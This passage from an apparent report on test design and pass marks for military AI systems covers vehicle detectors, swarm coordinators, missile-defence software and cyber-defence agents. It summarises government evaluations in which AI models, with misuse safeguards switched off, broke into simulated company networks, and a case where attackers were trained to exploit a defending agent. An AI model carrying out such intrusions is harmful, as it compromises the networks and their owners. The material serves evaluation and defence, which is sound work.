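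The number of analysts matters as well as the number of vehicles. Results from the same analyst are correlated, like results from the same flight, and the same correction applies. Suppose the analysts' true rates in the 600-vehicle test again vary with a standard deviation of about 8 points. If ten analysts look at 60 vehicles each, their 600 results carry about as much information as 150 independent ones. The lower bound drops to −6.5 points and the detector fails. If 60 analysts look at ten vehicles each, the lower bound is −4.9 points and the detector just passes. A baseline from only three people, such as volunteers in the project office, is close to useless even if they watch many clips.

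A five-point margin lets misses rise from 16 in 100 to 21, nearly a third more. If the analysts found 98% of vehicles, the same margin would allow three and a half times as many misses. Buyers can avoid this by setting the margin as a ratio, such as no more than 20% more misses than the analysts. They should also keep comparing new versions with the original baseline. If each version only has to come within five points of the one before, three updates could lower the share of vehicles found from 84% to 69% without any version failing.

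A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, for people as well as software. In the invented example used earlier, the network found 85% of targets with five false alarms an hour, and 60% with one every two hours. If analysts find 84% with five false alarms an hour, the network matches them. If they find 84% with only one every two hours, the network is 24 points behind. The fairest comparison uses separate footage to set the detector's threshold so that it raises about as many false alarms as the analysts do, and then compares detection rates. A supplier could pass a non-inferiority test on the detection rate alone by lowering the threshold.

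### A good comparison from medicine

Radiologists, like image analysts, look for rare things in large numbers of pictures. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reported the full results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, the normal procedure. In the other, software first scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

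The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, a difference of 12%. The confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more, so the AI-supported procedure met the criterion for non-inferiority. This does not show that it reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval included no difference. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% in the other group, with no more false alarms. Earlier results had shown a 44% cut in their reading workload.

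Several features of this trial would suit a defence test. Random assignment kept either procedure from getting the easier cases. The baseline was the real procedure, with two readers. Most importantly, the researchers waited to see which women fell ill instead of relying on the radiologists or the software to decide who had cancer, so they could count cancers that both had missed.

An army could assign reconnaissance flights at random to its present analysts or to the new arrangement, and put satellite trackers on the target vehicles to record where each one was. The result would apply only to the two arrangements compared. The Swedish trial, for example, compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who didn't, so it doesn't support removing the radiologists.

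### Planners against software in Las Vegas

The best-known defence comparisons come from the US Air Force's DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Companies spend about two weeks building planning tools, and military crews work on problems with and without them. The Air Force claimed that in the first experiment, in 2025, AI made planning seven times faster with no more mistakes than people made.

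In the second, the task was to choose the best available weapon for each target. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software produced 30 times as many options as human-only teams, with accuracy "on par with human performance". A general involved in the programme sounded less positive in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Staff had produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software had produced ten in about eight seconds, but not all of the software's plans were viable. Its errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather.

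Both accounts can be true if the people's plans weren't all viable either, but neither reports how accurate the people were. The Department of War mentions one tool whose recommendations were valid 70% of the time and says that a single adjustment would have raised this above 90%, a prediction that needed a new test. The error rate matters more when a tool produces many solutions. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 in an hour, and if 70% of 6,000 solutions are valid, somebody has to find the 1,800 invalid ones.

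In the third experiment, in September 2025, 97% of the best tool's courses of action were viable and tactically valid, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their courses of action met the same standard. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Even if people had produced only 25 plans, 12 of them valid, the 95% confidence interval for their success rate would run from about 28% to 69%.

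The test conditions were hard on the people, however, as the colonel in charge explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately taken participants outside their normal training and put them under pressure. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships and electronic warfare, and one participant was an airman with two years' training. They worked with unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and data. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing, which people forgot under pressure. The company behind the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the text so that its software could process them.

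The 97% is also the figure for the best of several tools, while the 48% appears to describe people in general. A fair comparison would compare the best tool with the best crew, or a typical tool with a typical crew. Neither account gives the number of plans or explains whether the judges knew which plans came from software, which could have made them kinder or harsher to it. Bad weather caused errors in the second experiment, but the third included it only when organisers announced its effects by hand.

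The result is still decent evidence that a well-prepared tool can outperform ordinary crews under pressure. Staff officers in a war will also be tired, rushed and faced with unfamiliar problems, so a baseline from rested experts would have its own bias. The result is weak evidence about how the same tool would perform with raw classified data. The colonel said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. The latest experiment in the series compared baseline runs with runs that used companies' tools, according to Henley in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. That is the right design, but the account contains no accuracy figures.

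The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) recounts a 2020 contest in which software beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. By the formula for tests with no failures, five wins in five support only a true win rate of at least 55% with 95% confidence. That figure applies to one pilot in one simulator, so comparing the software with the air force's pilots would require testing it against many of them.

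### Soldiers, tanks and Project Maven

Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, uses AI to find objects in military imagery. In a much-quoted comparison similar to this report's running example, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's software did so about 60% of the time, falling to 30% in snow. Bloomberg published the figures in 2024, and the Kyiv Independent repeated them.

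These numbers are out of date, and they omit most of what a buyer would need, including the number of images, the soldiers' training, the time they had, and the false alarms from both the soldiers and the software. There is also no figure for soldiers in snow, where they presumably did worse too. If their accuracy also halved, snow made the task harder for both, but if it stayed at 84%, the software had a particular weakness that more winter images might fix.

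Maven has changed a great deal since. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* estimates that it has about 80,000 users, up from 20,000 in May 2025. In March 2026 the Pentagon ordered that it become a permanent programme with its own budget line. CSIS describes its performance as dramatically better than in 2024, but gives no detection rate. Pierson (2026), in *Sensing the Threat*, writes of models that outperform people at detection. As a former head of analysis at the US agency for imagery intelligence, Pierson is well placed to know, but the paper gives no accuracy figures either.

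The public record does contain evidence about speed. A targeting cell in one exercise cut its work from hours to minutes, the agency's director said in a speech reported by Breaking Defense (2025). CSIS quotes an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people with Maven matched the performance of a cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war. This compares an exercise with a war, and it compares only the output of the two cells. The hundredfold saving in staff is still impressive, but it doesn't measure how many of the targets the software identified correctly. A ministry that wants to know whether today's detectors outperform its analysts will have to test them against each other itself.

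### Where the human yardstick goes wrong

Many tests have no satellite trackers, so experts label the vehicles in the video and the testers treat those labels as the truth. Suppose 100 vehicles are present and the experts label only 90, because ten are well hidden. A detector finds 87 of the labelled vehicles and eight of the hidden ones, while an analyst finds 88 labelled vehicles and no hidden ones.

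| | Vehicles really found | Score against the labels | Apparent false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 95 of 100 | 96.7% | 8 |
| Analyst | 88 of 100 | 97.8% | 0 |

The analyst scores higher on both measures, although the detector found seven more vehicles. When people's answers are treated as the correct ones, software gets no credit for detecting things those people can't see.

Experts also disagree with one another. Even under the best viewing conditions, the volunteers in Kang and colleagues' study were unanimous on only 45% of the questions. Settling such cases by majority vote hides the disagreement, so testers should report how often the labellers disagreed. They should also send the disputed vehicles and the detector's "false alarms" to someone with better evidence, such as a closer photograph or a visit to the field. The people who made the labels should never also serve as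 the baseline, because they would be scored against their own labels.

Even with accurate labels, an AI system and human analysts can have similar overall scores but make very different errors. In a test with 1,000 vehicles, including 50 air-defence launchers, analysts might miss 160 vehicles, eight of them launchers, while the detector misses 170, 30 of them launchers. The detector's overall detection rate is only one percentage point lower, so it may well pass a non-inferiority test, but it finds 40% of the launchers and the analysts find 84%. The comparison with people therefore needs separate results for the most dangerous classes, as the pass marks do.

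Such differences are common. Each of the 20 models in Kang and colleagues' study correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that most people got wrong. For the stronger models, most of these questions came from three tests of real-world scenes or fine detail. Some models also failed on hundreds of questions that most people got right. People who work alongside the software need to know about these differences, but an average score doesn't show them.

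Identical detectors also make the same errors. Suppose an enemy moves in columns of ten vehicles of the same type, and a different analyst checks each vehicle. If each analyst independently misses 16% of vehicles, the chance that they miss an entire column is about one in 90 million. Now suppose a network finds every type of vehicle except one, and 16% of columns consist of that type. The network also misses 16% of vehicles on average, but the chance that it misses an entire column is 16%.

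Analysts share some weaknesses, because they took the same course and the same camouflage deceives many of them, but they are far from identical, and one who notices something odd can warn the others. Every drone in the swarm runs the same weights, so a second drone that looks from the same angle may well repeat the first one's mistake. Sharing weights also makes mistakes easier to fix, since one good update corrects every drone, while a thousand analysts need retraining. When the Ministry of Defence allows an argument that the risk is no greater than with people, that argument has to cover the worst day as well as the average one. Testers can check for shared mistakes by reporting how often the analysts and the drones each miss all the vehicles in a group.

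### Match people, beat them or ignore them?

Requiring an AI system to match the people who do the task now is reasonable, but it can set a low standard. Users will judge the system against what they had before anyway, according to the National Academies committee, and rejecting software that is as good as the present arrangement wastes analysts' time. But if crews really do produce valid plans only 48% of the time, a tool that is wrong half the time would meet the requirement.

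Many organisations expect AI to do better than people. Pierson observes that intelligence agencies often hold AI to a higher standard than analysts, and attributes this to analysts' personal responsibility for judgements that may lead to military action. A higher standard is also justified because AI can repeat errors and operate at a larger scale. GZERO Media (2026) reports that Maven went from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 once it included language models, while the ability to cross-check was eroding. If 2% of targets were wrong at both speeds, the number of wrong targets would rise from 20 a day to 100, making the risk five times as great with the same error rate.

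Requiring an AI system to beat people can delay the use of a better system, though. If a detector's true rate is 87% and the analysts' is 84%, a test with a 90% chance of showing that the detector is better needs about 2,350 vehicles for the detector and as many for the analysts. Until someone runs that test, the army goes without a detector that is already slightly better than its analysts.

A buyer could also set an absolute level based on the mission, regardless of how well people do the task. A missed ambush is just as dangerous to soldiers whether a person or an AI system missed it. But the mission may need more than either can deliver, and a strict absolute rule would then keep people doing the task even if the AI system were better at it. The three rules can be compared on invented cases, assuming a five-point margin for "match" and enough testing to rule out chance.

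| Mission needs | People find | AI finds | Match people | Beat people | Meet the need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 84% | 83% | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 90% | 84% | 88% | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 80% | 95% | 85% | Fail | Fail | Pass |

In the first case, the buyer should normally accept the detector, provided that its misses are no more dangerous than the analysts', because it does what the mission needs and frees people for other work. In the second, rejecting the detector would leave the army with analysts who fall even further short, so it makes sense to use it as an interim measure and tell commanders that it will miss 12% of vehicles. The contract owner still shouldn't record the 90% requirement as met.

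The buyer should therefore base the pass mark on what the mission needs, and use the human baseline to decide what to do when nothing reaches that mark. The army also needs the baseline to avoid replacing good people with software that is only adequate. This is the risk in the third case, where the AI meets the need but its detection rate is ten points lower than the analysts'. The buyer should keep the analysts in that case if there are enough of them.

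Often nobody does the task now. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. If nobody would otherwise watch a particular video, the software only has to beat a detection rate of zero on it, whatever the analysts scored in the test. Even a mediocre detector is therefore worth having for unwatched footage, so long as its false alarms don't take analysts away from the footage they do watch.

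## Where does the pass mark come from when no person does the task?

A buyer can judge whether 83% is a good score for a vehicle detector by asking analysts to watch the same video. Nobody can coordinate a hundred drones for comparison, so the pass mark for a swarm coordinator has to come from another source. It can be based on the outcome the mission needs, the harm the army will tolerate, or the performance of the best alternative without AI.

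### What puts a task beyond people

In cyber defence, people often cannot respond fast enough. The night before its troops invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russia launched software that made computers unusable. Engineers analysed it within hours, but it was still disabling Ukrainian computers at least a month later, as Lohn, Knack and colleagues recount in *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2023). An uncrewed vehicle may have no engineer at all. *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense of the Future Army Networks* (2018) argues that soldiers will lack the skills or time to defend such a vehicle's computers. The work would fall to an agent, which is software that chooses and takes actions itself. It would usually have to work alone because the enemy disrupts or watches the radio links.

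Scale can be the obstacle in network defence, as it is in swarm coordination. De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott (2019), in *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense*, expect the number of connected devices on the battlefield to outgrow the supply of cyber experts.

People can't interpret some signals until software turns them into a picture or a sound. A missile defence system, for example, has to tell warheads from decoys by differences in their radar echoes and infrared emissions. *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness* (Wilkening, 1999) calls this probably the greatest technical challenge in the field. Testers can count the software's mistakes if they know which object was the warhead, but they have no human score to compare with that count.

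Finally, there may be too many options to check. There are 10⁴⁰ ways to assign forty interceptors at different sites to ten incoming missiles. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) describes this assignment problem as NP-complete, which means that every known method guaranteed to find the best answer needs explosively more computing time as the numbers rise.

People can often still do part of the task. A cyber expert with an hour to think could choose a good response to an attack, so a buyer could base the pass mark for quality on experts' responses and the pass mark for timing on the mission. If an attack takes 30 seconds to spread from a ship's office computers to its engine controls, the agent has less than 30 seconds to respond, however long the experts took.

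### Working backwards from the mission

Suppose a base needs a 95% chance that none of ten incoming missiles gets through. If the defence stops each missile independently with probability p, it stops all ten with probability p¹⁰. Setting p¹⁰ = 0.95 gives p = 0.9949, so the defence needs about a 99.5% chance of stopping each missile.

For each missile, the sensors have to track it, the software has to assign suitable interceptors in time, and the interceptors have to hit it. If the sensors succeed 99.9% of the time and the interceptors 99.8%, the software needs:

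0.9949 / (0.999 × 0.998) = 0.998

The pass mark for the assignment software is therefore about 99.8%. Nobody had to assign interceptors by hand to set it, but showing that the software meets it would take about 1,500 trials without a failure.

The calculation can also show that a requirement cannot be met. Designers in the 1990s expected each interceptor to hit 80% to 85% of the time, according to Wilkening, who treats four shots per target as a reasonable maximum. Four independent shots at 80% stop a missile 99.8% of the time (1 − 0.2⁴), the figure used above, but four at 70% stop it only 99.2% of the time. The whole defence needs 99.5%, so at 70% even perfect software would not be enough, and the ministry should find this out before it signs a software contract.

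The pass mark also depends heavily on how the ministry words the outcome. If it would accept at most one missile getting through, the defence has to stop each missile only 96.3% of the time, and the software's pass mark drops to 96.6%. The software is then allowed to fail 16 times as often. That might be reasonable for conventional missiles aimed at a runway but would be unacceptable for nuclear ones aimed at a city. *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (2026) similarly separates two objectives for a defender who can see which threats have survived each round of shots. The defender may aim to clear the attack as quickly as possible or to stop every threat by a deadline. Software built for one objective could score badly in a test of the other.

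### Failures that come together

The missile calculation assumes independence twice, first between shots at the same missile and then between missiles. Both assumptions can fail.

A fault shared by all the interceptors would undo the benefit of firing four. In 2013 an American interceptor failed a test, reportedly because of its battery. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record*, the problem was apparently common to every interceptor of both types in service, and earlier tests under easier conditions had not exposed it. If such a fault disabled all four shots at one missile in a hundred, the chance of stopping all ten missiles would fall to 88%, even with perfect software, and firing more interceptors could never raise it above 90%.

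Dependence between missiles can raise the chance that none gets through while also making it more likely that many do. Suppose the software assigns interceptors correctly in 499 attacks out of 500 and gets all ten missiles wrong in the other. It still succeeds for 99.8% of missiles, and the chance that none gets through rises from 95% to 97% because the errors all fall in one attack instead of being spread over several. But in that attack, all ten missiles could hit the base. A requirement that counts only perfect defences would favour this software, so the buyer also needs a limit on the chance that many missiles get through together.

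### How much harm is tolerable?

A hazard analysis lists the ways a system could hurt people and traces the events that would have to happen first. It can give a pass mark for the swarm coordinator's safety. Suppose the army will tolerate one collision between a drone and a helicopter in ten million hours of swarm flying, and that one in every 400 drones to leave the permitted airspace would hit a helicopter. Drones can then be allowed to leave the airspace at most once every 25,000 hours. If a safety monitor blocks 99 of every 100 commands that would take a drone across the boundary, the pass mark for the coordinator is at most one such command every 250 hours.

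Each of these invented numbers would need its own evidence. If helicopters fly ten times as often in war as in the exercises used for the estimate, the coordinator's limit tightens to one command in 2,500 hours.

*Measuring Reliability*, a British discussion card developed with Dstl for project teams, recommends thresholds that balance operational need against the consequences of failure, but gives no numbers. It notes that combat may demand a much higher standard than training. Lohn and colleagues want policymakers to set initial targets for cyber agents according to the risk of the decisions each agent is allowed to take. An agent that can only block a suspicious connection would have a lower target than one that can shut down a ship's engines.

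A limit on harm only works alongside a pass mark for what the system must achieve, because inaction can also do harm. A swarm that never takes off will not hit a helicopter, but it will not find a tank. *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense of the Future Army Networks* argues that the risk of an agent's action has to be weighed against the death or destruction that an adversary could cause if the agent does nothing.

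### The best alternative without AI

*Measuring Reliability* also advises that AI should be at least as reliable as the people or traditional systems it replaces. Where no person does the task, the comparison may be with an existing system, a simple rule or doing nothing.

A simple rule can be very hard to beat. Hong (2026) proved in *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats* that spreading interceptors as evenly as possible across the threats is the best strategy when all the interceptors are identical, all the threats are identical and the defender fires everything at once. With 20 interceptors that each hit 80% of the time, even spreading lets through an average of 0.4 missiles out of ten, while assigning each interceptor at random lets through 1.9. A supplier whose software lets through 1.0 could truthfully advertise that it nearly halves the number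 that random assignment lets through, even though it lets through two and a half times as many as even spreading.

Hong's proof does not cover missiles that differ in speed and target, and there software may well do better than an even spread. The buyer can still include some test cases with identical missiles, where the software should match the even spread because no method can do better.

For a swarm, the obvious rule is to divide the area into strips and give one to each drone. Suppose the infantry company needs to find 80% of vehicles within 20 minutes, and the detector finds 90% of those a drone passes over. The coordinator has to get a drone over 89% of the vehicles in time (0.80 / 0.90). If fixed strips reach 93%, the army doesn't need a learned coordinator. But if the enemy shoots down four of the 20 drones at the start, their strips go unsearched and coverage falls to about 74%.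 A coordinator that reassigns the survivors and reaches 90% would then be worth buying. The comparison has to include the losses the army expects, or it will overstate how well fixed strips perform.

The existing system can change over time. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) reports that leading commercial products for protecting computers now contain AI components that act on their own. A buyer who compares a cyber agent with one of these products should record the product's version, because the supplier's next update could change the baseline.

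### The British cyber defence programme

Dstl's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme, which ended in March 2025, explored military systems that defend and repair themselves after a cyber attack. The engineering company Frazer-Nash ran the side that built agents, which included more than 100 research tasks worth over £20 million, and the defence company QinetiQ ran the side that tested the agents, according to Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025).

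QinetiQ's *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* describes a trial of the test process. QinetiQ independently evaluated agents trained by three other companies. The agents first defended a simulated military communications network, PrimAITE, against two types of automated attacker while simulated users went about their work. The best agent then moved to PalisAIDE, a more realistic network of virtual computers.

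The test blueprint has six phases, which QinetiQ does not name in its account. QinetiQ describes the process as repeated cycles of evaluation and refinement that gather evidence to reduce uncertainty. During these cycles, testers identify, estimate, report and update the main risks. QinetiQ scored the agents by how far they let the network's users achieve their mission objectives. Its comparison covered the network running without attacks or defence, the damage from attacks, the agent's ability to restore the network afterwards, any harm the agent did when there was no attack, and the agent's performance across scenarios.

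The harm an agent does on quiet days is easy to forget, but it can determine whether the agent is worth having. The invented figures below show the share of mission messages that arrive on time, with a set of fixed defensive rules for comparison.

| Defence | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 60% |
| Fixed rules | 98% | 80% |
| AI agent | 95% | 90% |

The agent is easily the best defence during an attack, but it sometimes blocks legitimate messages when there is no attack. It does better than no defence only if the network is under attack more than 9% of the time, and better than the fixed rules only above 23%. A supplier who tests only during attacks would not discover these thresholds.

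QinetiQ's account includes no scores. It reports gaps between the simulated and more realistic environments, caused by differences in configuration, and suggests more varied training. It also lists acceptance frameworks as future work, so the programme produced a way to measure agents but no public pass mark. Even the more realistic network was artificial, and the UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* cautions that tests in synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of real use.

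Other parts of the programme published results. In one early test, a learning agent's average score was higher than that of a defender acting at random in every case, and higher than that of a rules-based defender, written with an experienced cyber expert, in about half. According to the newsletter, GPT-4, with no special training, won 90% of its games in a simulation of a ship's control system and 100% in PrimAITE. The perfect score suggests that the PrimAITE scenario was too easy to distinguish a good agent from an excellent one.

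BAE Systems took the agent that had won a public cyber defence competition and trained new attackers to beat it. The agent proved highly exploitable, although it had performed best against the competition's own scripted attackers. A pass mark based on known attackers should therefore be paired with a second mark based on attackers trained against the agent. BAE Systems later reduced the weakness by training defenders against a growing collection of attackers.

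### Provisional marks

All three sources of a pass mark are open to challenge. Mission calculations depend on inputs that can prove badly wrong in war. In the 1991 Gulf War, poorly built Iraqi missiles broke up and swerved in flight, and each Patriot interceptor apparently hit only 9% to 25% of the time, or even less, according to Wilkening. At a 25% hit rate, a base that fired four interceptors at each missile would have about a 2% chance of stopping all ten missiles in an attack, however good its software.

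Much smaller input errors also matter. If interceptors hit 85% of the time instead of 80%, the pass mark for the assignment software falls to 99.6%. If they hit 75% of the time, it rises to 99.98%, which allows only about a seventeenth as many failures as at 85%. A buyer should calculate the mark for a range of plausible inputs and, if it varies this much, spend money on better interceptor data before negotiating the exact mark with the supplier.

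It is also hard to derive a pass mark from users who have never had such a system. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too broad, too narrow, subjective or untestable. In one project in the British programme, agents defended a convoy of supply vehicles and received five points for each vehicle that arrived on time with its cargo, four for each that arrived late with its cargo, and none for each that never arrived. Four late vehicles therefore score 16, while three on time and one lost score 15, but a unit about to run out of ammunition might strongly prefer the second outcome. The developers called the points relatively abstract and planned to refine them with military users.

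Researchers also have to choose weights when they combine several aims. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) gives 60% of the weight to keeping information secret and 20% each to keeping it correct and keeping it available, and notes that such weights depend on the application. On a warship under missile attack, availability would probably matter most, and changing the weights to reflect that could reverse the ranking of two agents.

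These are good reasons to distrust a permanent mark set at the start, but a project with no mark at all has nothing to test against. The buyer can instead set a provisional mark, limit what the system may do, and raise both together as evidence arrives. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends iterative testing and certification by task, which fit this approach. For a cyber agent, the stages might look like this:

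| Agent may | Invented pass mark |
|---|---|
| Recommend actions to a person | Does better than fixed rules in simulation, on quiet days as well as under attack |
| Block a connection for up to a minute | Restores 70% of the messages that an attack would stop; no more than one harmful block in 100 hours |
| Shut down and restore computers | Restores 85%, including against attackers trained to beat it; no more than one harmful action in 1,000 hours |

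While the agent only makes recommendations, users find out which mistakes they can accept, and their experience can help set the next pass mark. The buyer has to set that mark before the next test and run the test on new scenarios, or the mark will drift towards whatever the agent scores.

Suppliers can reasonably object that they cannot price a contract whose pass mark may rise. The contract can give them a range for each later mark, or a formula such as "half the failures of the fixed rules", along with payment for each stage. There is also a danger that everyone gets used to the provisional mark and nobody replaces it. It helps to give the mark an expiry date, after which the agent goes back to making recommendations if the ministry has not set the next one. The ministry should lower a mark only because it has learned something about the mission, for example that late supplies matter less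 than users feared, and never because the supplier's agent fell short.

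## How are outputs judged when no expert can check them?

A pass mark sets how often a swarm coordinator must produce a good plan, but testers also need a way to tell whether a plan is good. If the coordinator sends drone 7 north and drone 12 along the river, no officer can tell from the map whether another plan would have found more vehicles.

In software engineering, a test oracle is a procedure that distinguishes a system's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour (Barr, Harman and colleagues, *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, 2015). The oracle problem is the difficulty of finding such a procedure. For the vehicle detector, a tracker on each vehicle or a person looking at the image can usually serve as the oracle. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) describes autonomous systems as a critical case, because it can be immensely difficult to decide whether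 their behaviour meets the requirements.

An oracle can accept a bad output or reject a good one, and Barr and colleagues note that practical oracles cannot in general avoid both errors. Many oracles are also partial, meaning they give an answer for only some inputs. Testers of a swarm coordinator therefore have to combine several partial oracles and know which errors each one misses.

### Planting the answer

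Testers can set up tests whose correct answers they already know. Before a swarm flight, they park 40 vehicles and record where each one is, and afterwards they count how many the swarm reported. To test software that locates enemy radios from faint signals at many receivers, they set up transmitters at surveyed positions. To test a cyber agent, they plant faults in a network. They can then check the output even if nobody could have worked out the answer from the data the system receives.

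This method is better at exposing misses than false alarms, because a reported vehicle that nobody planted might be a mistake or a real vehicle, such as a farmer's lorry, and someone has to go and look to find out which.

Testers can also use planted faults to estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose they plant 20 faults in a network, and the agent finds 16 of them plus eight that nobody planted. If both kinds are equally hard to find, the agent has found 80% of the real faults too, so there were about ten and two remain. But testers plant the faults they can think of, and the real ones may be subtler. If the agent has found only 40% of the real faults, there were 20 and 12 remain.

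Planted vehicles have a similar weakness. The soldiers who park them have to drive them away again, so the vehicles tend to stand near tracks. A coordinator that searches mainly along tracks will score well in the test but miss a launcher that an enemy has dragged deep into a wood. People who know the opponent's habits should choose the positions, and the supplier should not learn the positions before the test.

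### Recording the outcome

Testers can also record only whether the mission succeeded, without judging each decision. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, did this when it asked three OpenAI models to break into a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two newer models succeeded in every completed run and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

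An earlier AISI network, The Last Ones, had a planted 32-step attack route, which let testers measure partial progress. AISI reported that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the route in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Zero Energy has no planted route, so AISI had no intended solution to compare with the models' methods.

The test described in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) didn't need an expert to judge the result. The models had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of one administrator account. A tester can compare the recovered hash with the correct one in a second, although GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to find it.

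Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11. By the formula for tests with no failures, 12 successes in 12 runs support a true success rate of at least 78% with 95% confidence. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. That model's lower bound is 76% if testers exclude the run and 66% if they count it as a failure, so a contract should specify beforehand how to count interrupted runs.

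These figures apply only to Zero Energy. Twelve runs are a fair sample of how the model behaves, but they are a sample of only one network. The conditions narrow the claim further:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse.
- Automated protection was running, but no security team watched the network or responded.
- A Windows feature that protects login secrets was off because it worked badly with the simulation, and the software lacked recent security updates.
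- The network was small, with no cloud services or real users.
- An error in the router's settings let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing computers.

The result therefore shows that the models could take over this network from a favourable starting position while nobody was defending it, but not that they could get past a security team. According to Thesis9, AISI plans to test attacks from outside the network and attacks from an existing foothold separately in the next version.

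AISI also describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", since better tools or human help might improve the models' performance. That is reasonable when testing whether a capability exists, because one success proves it. But a ministry deciding whether to accept a system needs to know how reliably it works in the field, where it could be less reliable than in tests under easier conditions.

Testers can also learn little about individual decisions from a mission's outcome. A swarm might find every vehicle because the enemy parked carelessly, and two drones might have missed each other by a metre on the way. In a simulator, testers can check a decision by changing it and rerunning the mission many times with each version. If the swarm finds 90% of vehicles on average with the original plan and 94% when drone 7 goes south instead, the original decision was poor, at least in the simulator.

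### How far from the best possible plan?

Testers can sometimes find the best plan among a huge number of options without trying them all. If twenty drones divide twenty areas, one each, and the only aim is to minimise total flying time, a method that the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1955 finds the best division. Testers can then compare every plan the system produces with the best one. Real coordinators usually have to solve a harder problem, in which each drone visits several areas and the order matters. As with assigning interceptors, exact methods become too slow as the number of drones and areas grows.

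In small cases, a computer can find the best plan by checking every possible one. Four drones can visit eight areas in about 6.7 million ways, but for 20 drones and 40 areas the number is about 10⁶³, which is too many to check. Testers can run the coordinator on a few hundred small cases and measure the optimality gap, which is how much worse its plan is than the best one. If the best plan takes 20 minutes and the coordinator's takes 21, the gap is 5%.

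It is uncertain whether the result extends to large swarms. If the average gap is 1% with three drones, 2% with four, 4% with five and 8% with six, the buyer should expect a much larger gap with twenty. A gap that stays at 2% is encouraging, but problems such as radio congestion might appear only in larger swarms.

For a full-sized swarm, testers can calculate a limit that no plan could exceed. In an earlier example, a coordinator lost four of its 20 drones at the start and still got a drone over 90% of the vehicles in 20 minutes. Suppose each surviving drone sees a strip 100 metres wide and flies at 15 metres a second:

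area per drone = 0.1 km × 18 km = 1.8 km²

area for 16 drones = 28.8 km²

If the search area is 30 km² and the vehicles are equally likely to be anywhere in it, no plan can be expected to pass over more than 96% of them. The coordinator's plan is therefore within six percentage points of the best possible plan, even though nobody knows what that plan is.

Comparing an output with a limit on the best possible result is one of the few ways to confirm that the output is good when no expert can judge it. It works only if the gap between the two is small. If the coordinator had reached 70% of the limit, the plan might have been poor, or the limit might have been too generous, since real drones lose time turning and flying to their areas. The testers would need a tighter limit that accounted for that lost time.

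Neither exact solutions nor limits can reveal a badly chosen objective, such as one that counts a lorry and an air-defence launcher equally.

### Checking a plan in pieces

People who cannot judge a whole plan can often check its parts. They can confirm that each drone has enough charge to fly its route and return, that no two drones are ever within 50 metres of each other, and that the predicted coverage matches the routes. Because each check has a definite answer, engineers can write a short conventional program to apply them all to every plan. The program will catch impossible plans and false predictions, but it can't show whether a much better plan exists.

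The program should check every step for which engineers can write a rule, so that reviewers can spend their time on steps that need judgement, such as deciding whether a particular wood is worth searching. Spot checks miss many errors. If two steps in a 200-step plan are bad, a reviewer who checks 20 at random has only a 19% chance of finding at least one.

Steps that are right individually can still add up to a bad plan. Suppose every drone searches its own area perfectly, but a 50-metre strip between neighbouring areas is assigned to no drone. Every step passes review, but the swarm misses anything in the strips. The review also needs some checks on the whole plan, such as whether the areas together cover the full map.

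The steps also have to be the ones the drones will follow. If a network produces the routes and a separate program explains them, a reviewer who finds the explanation sensible has learned little about the routes.

### Metamorphic testing: rotate the map

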